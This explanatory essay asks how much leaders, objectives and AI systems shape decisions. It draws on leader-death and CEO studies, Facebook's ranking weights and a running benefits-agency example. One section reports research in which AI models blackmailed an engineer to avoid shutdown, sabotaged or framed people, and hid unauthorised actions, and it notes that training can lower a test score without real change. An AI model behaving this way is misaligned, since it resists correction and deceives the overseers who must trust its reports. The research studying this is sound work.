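In the benefits agency example, the director changes 200,000 decisions by assumption. In a real organisation, nobody can see what would have happened under another leader, system or objective. Comparing results before and after a change can mislead, because voters and boards often replace leaders when things are going badly. Some researchers have therefore looked for changes whose timing nobody chose.

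### When a national leader dies

In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied national leaders who died in office between 1945 and 2000. They excluded assassinations, which may be reactions to the state of the country, and kept 57 deaths from illness or accident for which they had enough data. For each death, they compared average economic growth per person in the five years before and the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

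A single death shows little, because growth is erratic. In these countries its standard deviation was about 6 percentage points a year. Even if leaders made no difference, the gap between two five-year averages would have a variance of

2σ²/T = 2 × 6² / 5 = 14.4

where σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth and T is the number of years in each average. A change of 3 or 4 points would therefore be unremarkable. Jones and Olken asked whether the changes were unusually large across all 57 deaths. They divided each squared change by the variance expected for that country and averaged the results, which should give about 1 if leaders don't matter. They got 1.31.

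If leaders' effects on annual growth have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, replacing one leader with an unrelated one adds 2 × 1.5² = 4.5 to the variance. This raises the variance from 14.4 to 18.9, or 1.31 times as much. Jones and Olken therefore estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 points a year. After five years, a country that grows by 3.5 percent a year is nearly 8 percent richer than if it had grown by 2 percent.

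If leaders made no difference, a result this large would still turn up about 6 percent of the time by one test and 2 percent by the other. This is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that leaders affect growth. The evidence is stronger because growth showed no unusual change when the tests used false death dates five or six years earlier, and because growth didn't predict when leaders would die.

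The average change in growth was almost zero, because some countries did better after a leader's death and others did worse. In China, growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent afterwards. In Mozambique, it rose from −7.7 percent under Samora Machel to 2.4 percent afterwards.

The effect was concentrated in autocracies. The ratio was 1.62 across the deaths of 29 autocrats, which implies an effect of 2.1 points a year. It was 1.00 across the deaths of 22 democratic leaders, which is no sign of an effect. Among the autocrats, Jones and Olken found a strong effect for the nine who ruled without political parties and none for the 15 whose countries had parties. They conclude that leaders matter where other institutions are too weak to constrain them.

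But a leader may also need institutions strong enough to carry out decisions. Jones and Olken found no leader effects in the poorest countries, even under autocrats, and speculate that leaders of weak or failed states had little capacity to put their decisions into effect. This fits Ashby's comparison with a crane, whose driver can't lift anything without an engine. The evidence is only suggestive, because the poorest group included just 11 autocrats.

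The result for democracies doesn't prove that their leaders are unimportant. The method compares each leader with their successor, so it misses the influence of a leader whose successor is similar. If a governing party replaces a dead prime minister with a like-minded colleague, growth may continue as before, even if the opposition's candidate would have changed it. With only 22 deaths, the method could also miss a small effect.

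Jones and Olken also looked at how leaders might have affected growth. Inflation shifted after the deaths of autocrats. The evidence for changes in government spending and trade was weak or mixed. They found no unusual change in armed conflict, although wars are rare enough that they could have missed such a change.

### When a chief executive is in hospital

*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) uses the illness of chief executive officers (CEOs) instead of their death. It compares each firm's performance while its CEO is in hospital with the same firm's performance at other times. Because the firm and CEO stay the same, the comparison avoids the problem that good firms may attract good CEOs. The paper uses data on 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. An earlier version, *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (2012), reports that firms underperformed while their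 CEOs were sick.

Bennedsen and colleagues studied firms whose CEOs went into hospital and found that CEOs had a significant effect on both profitability and investment. The effect was larger for younger CEOs and in growing firms, family-controlled firms and industries that depend on skilled staff. They found no similar effect on performance when other senior executives went into hospital, so the effect of a CEO's absence wasn't just the result of having one fewer manager.

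A hospital stay removes the CEO for a while but leaves their earlier choices in place, including the strategy, the people they hired and the systems they bought. If CEOs influenced their firms only through a few large past choices, a short absence should do little harm. The results suggest that part of their influence comes from continuing to monitor and intervene. However, the firms were mostly small and medium-sized, according to INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen teaches. The CEO of a small firm may do much of the detailed work personally, so the study can't separate the effect of losing the CEO's supervision from the effect of losing that work.

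Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, studied how share prices reacted when CEOs died and concluded that CEOs matter and that many of them reduce shareholder value. The deaths of old CEOs tended to raise the value of the company. The price reactions predicted changes in the firms' operating performance, so shareholders seem to have known which CEOs were holding their firms back.

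### How much of a company's profit does the CEO explain?

Most research on CEOs uses records of ordinary successions instead of deaths and illnesses. Researchers estimate how much of the variation in company performance is associated with who was CEO, and call this share the CEO effect. They usually measure performance by return on assets, which is profit as a percentage of the value of what the company owns.

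Variance decomposition adds explanations one at a time. Researchers first measure how much of the variation the year accounts for, then add the industry, then the firm. Finally, they add a label for each CEO and credit the CEOs with whatever extra variation the labels account for. Many estimates of this share are near 15 percent.

The estimated CEO effect depends on when CEOs are added to the analysis, just as the order of arrival mattered for the director and the builders of system A in the Shapley calculation. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, estimated a CEO effect of 18.0 percent when they added CEOs last and 52.8 percent when they added them first. Adding CEOs last gives the firm credit for anything the firm and its CEOs have in common.

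Markus Fitza objected in 2014 that much of the measured CEO effect could be luck. According to Carrier Management (2015), Fitza used data on the 1,500 largest US firms from 1993 to 2012 and found a CEO effect of 17.7 percent. When he replaced every firm's results with random numbers and repeated the calculation, the CEO effect still averaged 13.3 percent. He concluded that only about 4 or 5 percent of the variation was clearly distinguishable from chance.

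Random numbers produce a CEO effect because the average of a few random results usually differs between CEOs, and the method attributes these differences to the CEOs. Adding more labels accounts for more of the random variation. For pure noise, the expected share of variation explained is the number of added labels divided by one less than the number of observations. Quigley and Graffin's data cover 20,348 yearly results for 3,627 CEOs at 1,399 firms. Identifying the CEO as well as the firm therefore adds 2,228 labels, so the expected CEO effect is 2,228/20,347, or 11.0 percent. Quigley and Graffin found the same effect when they repeated Fitza's test with random numbers.

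| Factor | Share of variation in real results | Share in random numbers | Share in real results, adjusted for number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2.5% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Industry | 9.3% | 1.0% | 8.4% |
| Firm | 25.8% | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| CEO | 18.0% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Unexplained | 44.4% | 82.0% | 54.0% |

Quigley and Graffin accept that the raw figure is too high but argue that Fitza subtracted too much. Random data contain only noise, which the labels can appear to explain, but real data contain less of it because years, industries, firms and perhaps CEOs account for part of the variation. A standard adjustment for the number of labels lowers the CEO effect from 18 to 13 percent in the real data and removes it in the random data. Quigley and Graffin also used a multilevel model, which estimates how much CEOs really differ instead of counting every difference between their averages.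 The CEO effect was then 21.8 percent in the real data and 0.1 percent in the random data.

Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that better statistics don't remove the problem under more realistic assumptions about how chance affects firms. A multilevel model can separate out luck that changes every year, but it would have more trouble with a rise in the oil price that lasts as long as one CEO's tenure, because the data would look the same as if the CEO were good. Records of ordinary successions can't settle the dispute because they show association, not causation. The deaths and hospital stays are better evidence that CEOs have an effect, although they don't show which percentage is right.

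Both estimates imply larger dollar differences between CEOs than the percentages suggest, because variance is measured in squared units. In Quigley and Graffin's multilevel model, the variance between CEOs is 13.7, so the standard deviation is 3.7 percentage points of return on assets. For a company with $1 billion in assets, a CEO one standard deviation above average is worth $37 million a year. If Fitza's lowest estimate, 3.9 percent of variance, were right for the same firms, the standard deviation would be about 1.5 points, or $15 million a year.

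### Five points for a reaction

An objective can be an even simpler choice than a leader, since it may consist of a few numbers. In 2016, Facebook let users respond to posts with "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" as well as "like". According to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, Facebook's ranking algorithm gave each new reaction five times the weight of a like from 2017. Facebook's theory was that posts with many reactions kept people engaged.

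Suppose, as a simplification, that a post's score is its likes plus w times its reactions. One post has 100 likes and 40 reactions, and another has 250 likes and no reactions. With w = 1, the second post ranks higher, with a score of 250 to 140. With w = 5, the first ranks higher, with 300 to 250. The order changes when w passes 3.75. Choosing w from the whole numbers between 0 and 10 takes at most 3.5 bits, but the choice affects every feed that uses the formula.

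Facebook gave reactions a weight of five because reacting takes an extra step, which suggests a stronger emotional impression (Nieman Lab, 2021). But the weight was the same for good and bad emotions, and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, has acknowledged that people can use reactions to show dislike. Staff who worked on the platform's integrity warned that the weighting might amplify anger. Managers acted on only some of their concerns.

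Critics of this story point out that the weight also promoted posts that drew "love" reactions. Users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times, according to Reason (2021). At five points each, "love" contributed 55 billion points a week and "angry" about 2 billion. Facebook later cut the weight of "angry" to zero, as the Cato Institute notes. This had a small effect on total points, but it could greatly lower the score of a post that mainly made people angry. If all 40 reactions to the first post above were angry, its score would fall from 300 to 100.

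### Changing the feed and changing minds

To find out how the weights affected users, researchers need more than the weights themselves. They need to change the ranking for some people and leave it alone for others. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, allowed such an experiment during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some consenting users a feed that showed the newest posts first.

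These users spent much less time on the platforms and were less active, according to a summary by the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics (2023). They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content and fewer slurs on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* adds that related experiments that reduced reshared posts or posts from politically like-minded sources also found no change in attitudes.

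Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded that the results show the limits of changing feeds to make people less polarised. That is fair for the changes the researchers tested. But a newest-first feed changes several things at once, and the effects of some, such as more untrustworthy content and less incivility, could cancel out. A ranking designed to reduce one kind of content might affect attitudes even though the newest-first feed did not.

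The experiments may also understate the influence of whoever sets the objective for the whole platform. When one user gets a different feed, news publishers, politicians and the user's friends still write for the old algorithm. They might write different posts if Facebook changed the ranking for everyone. An experiment that assigns feeds to individuals can't detect that effect, because the different posts would reach the comparison group too.

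Still, people spent much less time on Facebook when researchers removed the ranking designed to keep them engaged, so by that standard the objective worked. Any change in their politics was at most a side effect, and people's politics depend on much else besides a feed.

### Does a stated objective reach an AI model's conduct?

Unlike a feed algorithm, which applies its weights exactly, an AI model trained to follow a written objective has to interpret it in situations its developers never described. Anthropic's constitution for Claude states how Claude should act and why. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested how far training based on this constitution carries over to new situations.

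Kutasov and colleagues started from the finding that, in fictional test scenarios, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4 had received nearly all its safety training in ordinary conversations, whereas the tests had it act as an agent with tools. The researchers think this gap was the main cause, and that Claude relied instead on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about dangerous AI. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

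The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, with examples of good behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that explain the ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
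| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is surprising because the advice data looks much less like the test. In that data a user has the dilemma and Claude only discusses it, yet training on it worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases similar to the test. The content of the advice mattered more than its format. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training.

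Training on cases like the test also failed to reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, though it lowered the score on the test itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training cases. A developer who looked only at the blackmail score would have thought the model had adopted the objective.

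In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, none of which targeted blackmail. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, and in related experiments the benefits lasted through later training that rewards good results. But a model can learn what the constitution says without fully adopting it. Models trained this way gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this gap persisted even in Opus 4.5.

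Alignment training "often generalizes poorly", according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written in December by a member of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models. Lindsey adds that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey also warns that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to find out why an objective failed to change their behaviour.

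The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues show that training can carry over, but many of the methods they tried failed, and they worked mostly with smaller and older models. Lindsey describes a general difficulty and gives no rate to compare with theirs. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating. The written objective would then compete with the one the rewards imply.

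Another experiment shows which human choices matter when people delegate training to AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests that the agents hadn't trained against and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

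Giving the agents a human researcher's idea to start from didn't improve their results. The choice of failure and tests still determined what the agents tried to fix. But people already knew how to measure these failures. The same approach would be risky for a failure with no good test, because agents could improve the score without fixing the problem.

### Large effects and intended effects

The studies of leaders are good evidence that one person at the top can change a great deal, but weaker evidence that the person gets what they want. Mao did not aim for slow growth, and a CEO whose company's share price rose after their death had presumably not been trying to keep it low. Such effects are at least partly unintended. To measure control, researchers would have to record each leader's aims and compare results under different aims.

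Facebook's ranking and Claude's training come closer to this, because the aim is on record. Both had more effect on what their designers directly worked on, such as time spent or performance on a familiar test, than on less direct results. Jones and Olken, however, detected an effect of leaders on growth but no clear effect on government spending or trade, which leaders control more directly, so influence does not always fade with distance. Still, success on the results closest to a choice is poor evidence of success on others. If the benefits agency's director asks for a system that treats widows fairly and tests it only on widows' applications, a perfect score does not show how it treats orphans.

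## If many small human decisions are replaced by one large one, has human influence fallen?

One high-level choice often replaces many smaller ones. Suppose the benefits agency used to employ 200 caseworkers, who each decided 5,000 applications a year. It then lets them go, and a director chooses whether system A or system B will decide all 1,000,000 applications. The caseworkers' choices could carry up to 1,000,000 bits a year, while the director's carries at most 1. Yet a person still put the system in charge, and without that choice no applicant would get a decision.

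The drop from 1,000,000 bits to 1 overstates the loss, because rules already settle most of the caseworkers' decisions. Suppose any two caseworkers would disagree on 5 percent of files. If they disagree only on close calls, and each settles those as if by tossing a coin, then about 10 percent of files must be close calls, since two tosses match half the time. The rules then leave about 100,000 bits for the caseworkers to decide, some of which reflect good judgement and some only which caseworker happened to open the file.

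The director's choice between systems A and B affects only the 200,000 applications on which they disagree. The other 800,000 applicants get the same answer under both systems, and their results depend on the people who built the systems and wrote the rules. Part of the caseworkers' influence has therefore gone to those people instead of the director.

### What the agency loses and gains

A caseworker may know that the town's largest employer closed last week, although an applicant's file still shows a full-time wage. The system can use that fact only if somebody enters it in the file. Caseworkers could notice thousands of such details without anyone planning for them.

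Caseworkers could also refuse an order. Suppose a minister tells the agency to reject everyone from one region, and each person who has to carry out the order has a 5 percent chance of refusing. With 200 caseworkers, 10 would refuse on average, and the chance that nobody would refuse is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. If one director carries out the order instead, the chance of no refusal is 95 percent. Real caseworkers would influence one another, so refusals might spread or never start. Still, the minister now needs the cooperation of only one person instead of many.

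Dividing the work among many people also limits the damage from a single misunderstanding. Suppose any decision-maker, human or machine, has a 5 percent chance of misreading a rule and wrongly rejecting 10 percent of applicants. About 10 of the 200 caseworkers would misread it and wrongly reject 500 people each, or 5,000 in total. A single system would usually make no such mistake, but one time in 20 it would wrongly reject 100,000 people. The average is 5,000 in both cases, but 100,000 wrongful rejections are practically impossible if the 200 caseworkers err independently.

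On the other hand, 100,000 wrong rejections with one cause are easier to notice and correct than the separate habits of ten caseworkers. A single system can also give identical applicants the same answer, whereas two caseworkers might not. And it lets people vote on the agency's practice. Parliament could have both systems decide last year's applications, publish the 200,000 disagreements and then choose one of the systems. A count of bits would not reflect this gain, because a vote by the whole country on A or B still selects one of two results.

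### Institutions that no longer need people

The minister's need for cooperation could affect how the agency treats people even if no caseworker ever refused an order. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures have kept serving people because they needed people to take part. Their argument has four steps:

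1. AI becomes a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, including making decisions.
2. Organisations face pressure to use it, and those that resist lose out to those that don't.
3. Institutions then have less reason to serve people. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits instead of its citizens' labour, for example, has little incentive to make sure they are represented.
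4. Losses in one area make it harder to resist in others. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use their money to influence politics and culture, which might otherwise have protected those workers.

Humans could lose influence without any AI system disobeying anyone or seeking power, so Kulveit and colleagues think that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it. They warn that the loss could become effectively irreversible, and say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

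To run the benefits agency, a government used to need 200 people willing to apply its rules and perhaps defend them to their neighbours, but now it needs only a director and a supplier. Applicants might get exactly the same decisions the day after the switch, so a study of outcomes would find no change. Any harm would come later, when a government wanted to treat applicants badly and no longer needed 200 people to go along with it.

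Kulveit and colleagues go further and say that society has stayed aligned with people's interests only because it needed them. This is hard to establish from how states treat people whose labour they don't currently need. Many of these people receive benefits, but they often vote, have relatives who work or may work again themselves, so their treatment doesn't show how a state would behave if it hardly needed anyone. The argument offers a believable mechanism and a forecast, but evidence that AI is replacing workers would support only its first steps.

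### Delegating more and achieving more

Other writers think people can hand over a great deal of work and end up with more influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they wouldn't necessarily be disempowered in an important sense. Many proposed measures of disempowerment don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. A count of the agency's automated decisions would have this problem. If the system answers in a day instead of three months, applicants can pay their rent on time, which increases what they can achieve.

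Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research organisation RAND, studies how AI could erode human agency, but feels AI has increased his own. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he says he can now write apps and build simulations, which he never expected to be able to do. He writes down his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries he would otherwise tend to accept whatever it gave him.

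People may also care about taking part, whatever the result. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) studied what people want from AI agents in everyday life and at work. Participants judged separately how much work an agent should do, how closely people should stay involved, how much the agent should lead and who should make the important decisions. They also valued some activities for the experience of doing them. So a caseworker who liked helping people could lose something that matters even if every applicant were better off.

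*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes ordinary delegation from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. The paper accepts that many reasonable acts of delegation can together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change objectives. Both sides could therefore be right about the benefits agency, since delegation could help people achieve more this year but make it harder to change course in ten years. They disagree mostly about whether people will still be able to revise what they have delegated, which can't be determined from the number of tasks handed over.

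### Who can settle a decision?

The RAND paper *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to track this kind of change. Its model is about decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a choice by agreeing with each other, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. In a committee of three that decides by majority, any two members form a minimal decisive coalition.

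Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- how decisive coalitions are distributed, which shows who can settle which choices
- how large the minimal coalitions are
- who belongs to the minimal coalitions, and in particular how many members are human

For example, suppose the committee of three gives votes to two AI systems. It now has five members and needs three votes to pass a decision. There are ten minimal winning coalitions, and only one is all human. The three humans can still win if they vote together, but one human who sides with both AI systems can outvote the other two.

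The metrics give mixed results for the benefits agency. Before the change, the caseworker who held a file could settle it alone, so the minimal coalition for a single application had one member. The director can also settle any of the 200,000 disputed applications alone, so the minimal coalition for each of those still has one member. But guaranteeing at least 500,000 approvals would once have taken 100 caseworkers willing to approve everything, and the director can now do it alone by choosing system A, which approves about 600,000. The distribution of influence has also changed, because 200 people used to be decisive over 5,000 applications each, and now the director alone is decisive over the 200,000 disputed ones.

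Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI can reduce human agency. One is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people have a role in decisions, as when the agency let its caseworkers go. Another is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. This would happen if the agency set up an appeals panel of two officials and an AI system, each with one vote, because the system and one official could overrule the other official.

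The remaining pathway is AI agenda control, in which AI affects which options reach the people who decide. Suppose 20 systems are for sale, and an AI purchasing assistant shows the director only A and B. Only one person, the director, can settle the choice, so the size and composition of the coalition look the same as before. But the director may never hear of a system they would have preferred, like the voters who could only accept or reject the budget an official proposed. To detect this, an auditor would have to examine the 18 systems the assistant left out.

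In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. In his interview with RAND, Boudreaux describes this as AI systems being in control. He says it could be irreversible because the AI systems would have to decide to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be complicated and expensive.

The formal condition can also hold without any AI in the coalition. At the agency, the director alone is decisive for every choice people there still make. An auditor would need to check who is in the coalition to tell rule by AI from rule by one person, and the caseworkers have lost their say either way.

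Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks an AI system covers. The override rate is hard to interpret without tests for rubber-stamping. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as government and the military. They recommend regular checks on whether an organisation could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping people who know how to do the work.

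RAND is developing "agency audits" to apply the model. The coalition metrics will be most useful alongside other measures, because directors score as fully decisive even if they sign whatever an AI adviser recommends or their choice affects only ten applications.

### Governing society or completing a task

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over authority to superintelligent AI (AI far more intelligent than people), and that in many cases it should. Supporters of this view argue, for example, that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less or not at all.

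Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in favour of turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said people should have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

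Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026, Newsweek) reports him saying that the Axios story blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task from start to finish. He opposes government by AI even if it would be more efficient, and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy.

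*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks it is clearly desirable in many cases to let AI act more independently when it drives a car, designs a cancer drug or writes software. But he would consider slowing or stopping some uses to limit job losses or to keep AI from developing more powerful AI by itself. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by the report that Amodei disputed.

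All of these executives sell systems that take over human work, and Castro notes that their stated positions may be closer than the argument suggests. Amodei's distinction is still worth testing on the benefits agency, where deciding one application under a rule parliament wrote looks like a task, while deciding who deserves support looks like governing.

System A may set policy as well as carry out routine tasks. If the law promises help to people in "serious hardship", somebody has to decide what counts as serious. A caseworker's interpretation affects 5,000 people, but System A's affects every applicant in the country, so it works like a national policy even though each decision is a routine task. Policy and routine tasks are much harder to tell apart across a million decisions of the same kind than in one car journey.

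The system is carrying out a policy that people still control if someone outside it, such as parliament, can find out how it interprets the phrase and make it use a different meaning. If nobody can, the system is governing in this area, even if everyone calls its work a task.

### When helping one person hinders another

An AI system can serve one person well while leaving another with less influence. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms, so others on the team struggle to find one. The paper calls people in this position bystanders.

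Yang and colleagues simulated the problem on small grids of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walked towards a goal, which reappeared elsewhere whenever they reached it. An assistant learned to help only the user. One version increased the user's empowerment, while another inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. Yang and colleagues then measured how much information the bystander's actions carried about the state of the grid three steps later. They used the bystander's actual behaviour instead of the best possible pattern of actions, and compared the result with what happened when the assistant acted at random.

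They generated 100 grids for each of four levels of ability. The table gives the share of grids in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Assistant increased the user's empowerment | Assistant inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

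Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite the range of 27 to 56 percent for assistants that increase a user's empowerment. The assistants harmed bystanders in different ways. In one grid, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant never moved it because freeing the bystander didn't help the user.

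The 96 percent figure comes from assistants that kept freezing the bystander. Yang and colleagues think these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The assistants that increased empowerment already expected the bystander to move at random, so they had less reason to freeze it.

Yang and colleagues count any drop in the bystander's empowerment, however small, as disempowerment. If an assistant's effect on the bystander were equally likely to be good or bad, the bystander would lose empowerment in about half the grids. The 27 to 56 percent range therefore shows that harm is common, but not that these assistants harm bystanders on average. The 96 percent figure is much stronger evidence of a systematic effect. Real colleagues would adapt or complain, but the simulated bystanders never did.

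Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that increased the sum of both people's empowerment, which meant choosing to give them equal weight. They tested it on 106 grids in which the assistant that served only the user had harmed the bystander. The bystander gained in 52 percent of these grids and saw no significant change in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

At the agency, the caseworkers and applicants have no part in the director's choice. The caseworkers lose their say over individual files. Unless the agency allows appeals, applicants also lose the chance to explain an unusual situation to someone with the power to act on it.

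### A profile with four entries

Because these gains and losses go to different people, it makes sense to report several measures side by side. A profile of a high-level choice could have four entries:

- **Size of effect:** how many decisions change if a different but equally realistic person makes the choice
- **Response to instructions:** how many of the decisions that a new instruction should change actually change
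- **Reversibility:** how long it takes to replace a decision-maker that is doing badly
- **Sharing:** how many people have a part in the choice, and how many of them must agree

The table applies this to the agency, using invented figures. Parliament has told the agency to start paying widows whose papers are incomplete, which should change 20,000 decisions a year. The last column adds an arrangement in which a 101-member assembly chooses the system by majority vote, and 20 experienced caseworkers stay on, practise on closed files and can train others if the system fails.

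| Entry | 200 caseworkers | One director | Assembly of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of effect | 250 decisions for each caseworker | 200,000 decisions | 200,000 decisions |
| Response to instructions | 14,000 of 20,000 | 19,600 of 20,000 | 19,600 of 20,000 |
| Reversibility | One week, to reassign a caseworker's files | Two years, to hire and train new caseworkers | Six months, with trainers already there |
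| Sharing | 200 people, who each decide their own files | One person | 101 people, of whom 51 must agree |

The choice of system carries one bit of information whether the director or the assembly makes it, but the assembly's choice is easier to reverse and many more people share in making it.

The profile also shows that the caseworkers have lost their influence. The director can now change 800 times as many decisions as one caseworker could. Parliament has gained influence too, because its instruction now reaches 5,600 more widows. Whether applicants have lost influence depends partly on whether they were better at persuading a caseworker or at getting parliament to change the law.

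Combining the profile into a single score can hide important differences. Suppose an evaluator gives the caseworkers 2 points out of 10 for size, 7 for response, 9 for reversibility and 8 for sharing, and gives the director 9, 10, 6 and 1. Both arrangements score 26, although one divides power among 200 people and the other gives it to one person. If the system later stopped responding to instructions altogether, the director's total would still be 16, even though nobody could steer the system.

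Multiplying the four scores would solve that problem, because a zero for response would make the product zero. But it would also let a person make up for taking power from others by using it on a larger scale, because doubling the score for size would cancel out halving the score for sharing.

Adding up different people's power hides inequality in the same way. Two people with 3 bits of power each have the same total as one person with 6 bits and another with none. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by combining individual power with a formula that gives more weight to those who have least:

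total power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × individual power)

The sum covers everyone affected, and a larger ξ penalizes inequality more. With ξ = 1, the equal pair scores 2 and the unequal pair scores slightly below zero. If one member of the equal pair dropped to 1 bit, no increase in the other's power could raise the total above 1.

The result still depends on a value judgement, because whoever sets ξ decides which arrangement counts as giving people more power. The equal pair scores lower than two people who have 2.4 and 6 bits when ξ = 1 (2.00 against 2.29), but higher when ξ = 2 (5.00 against 4.79).
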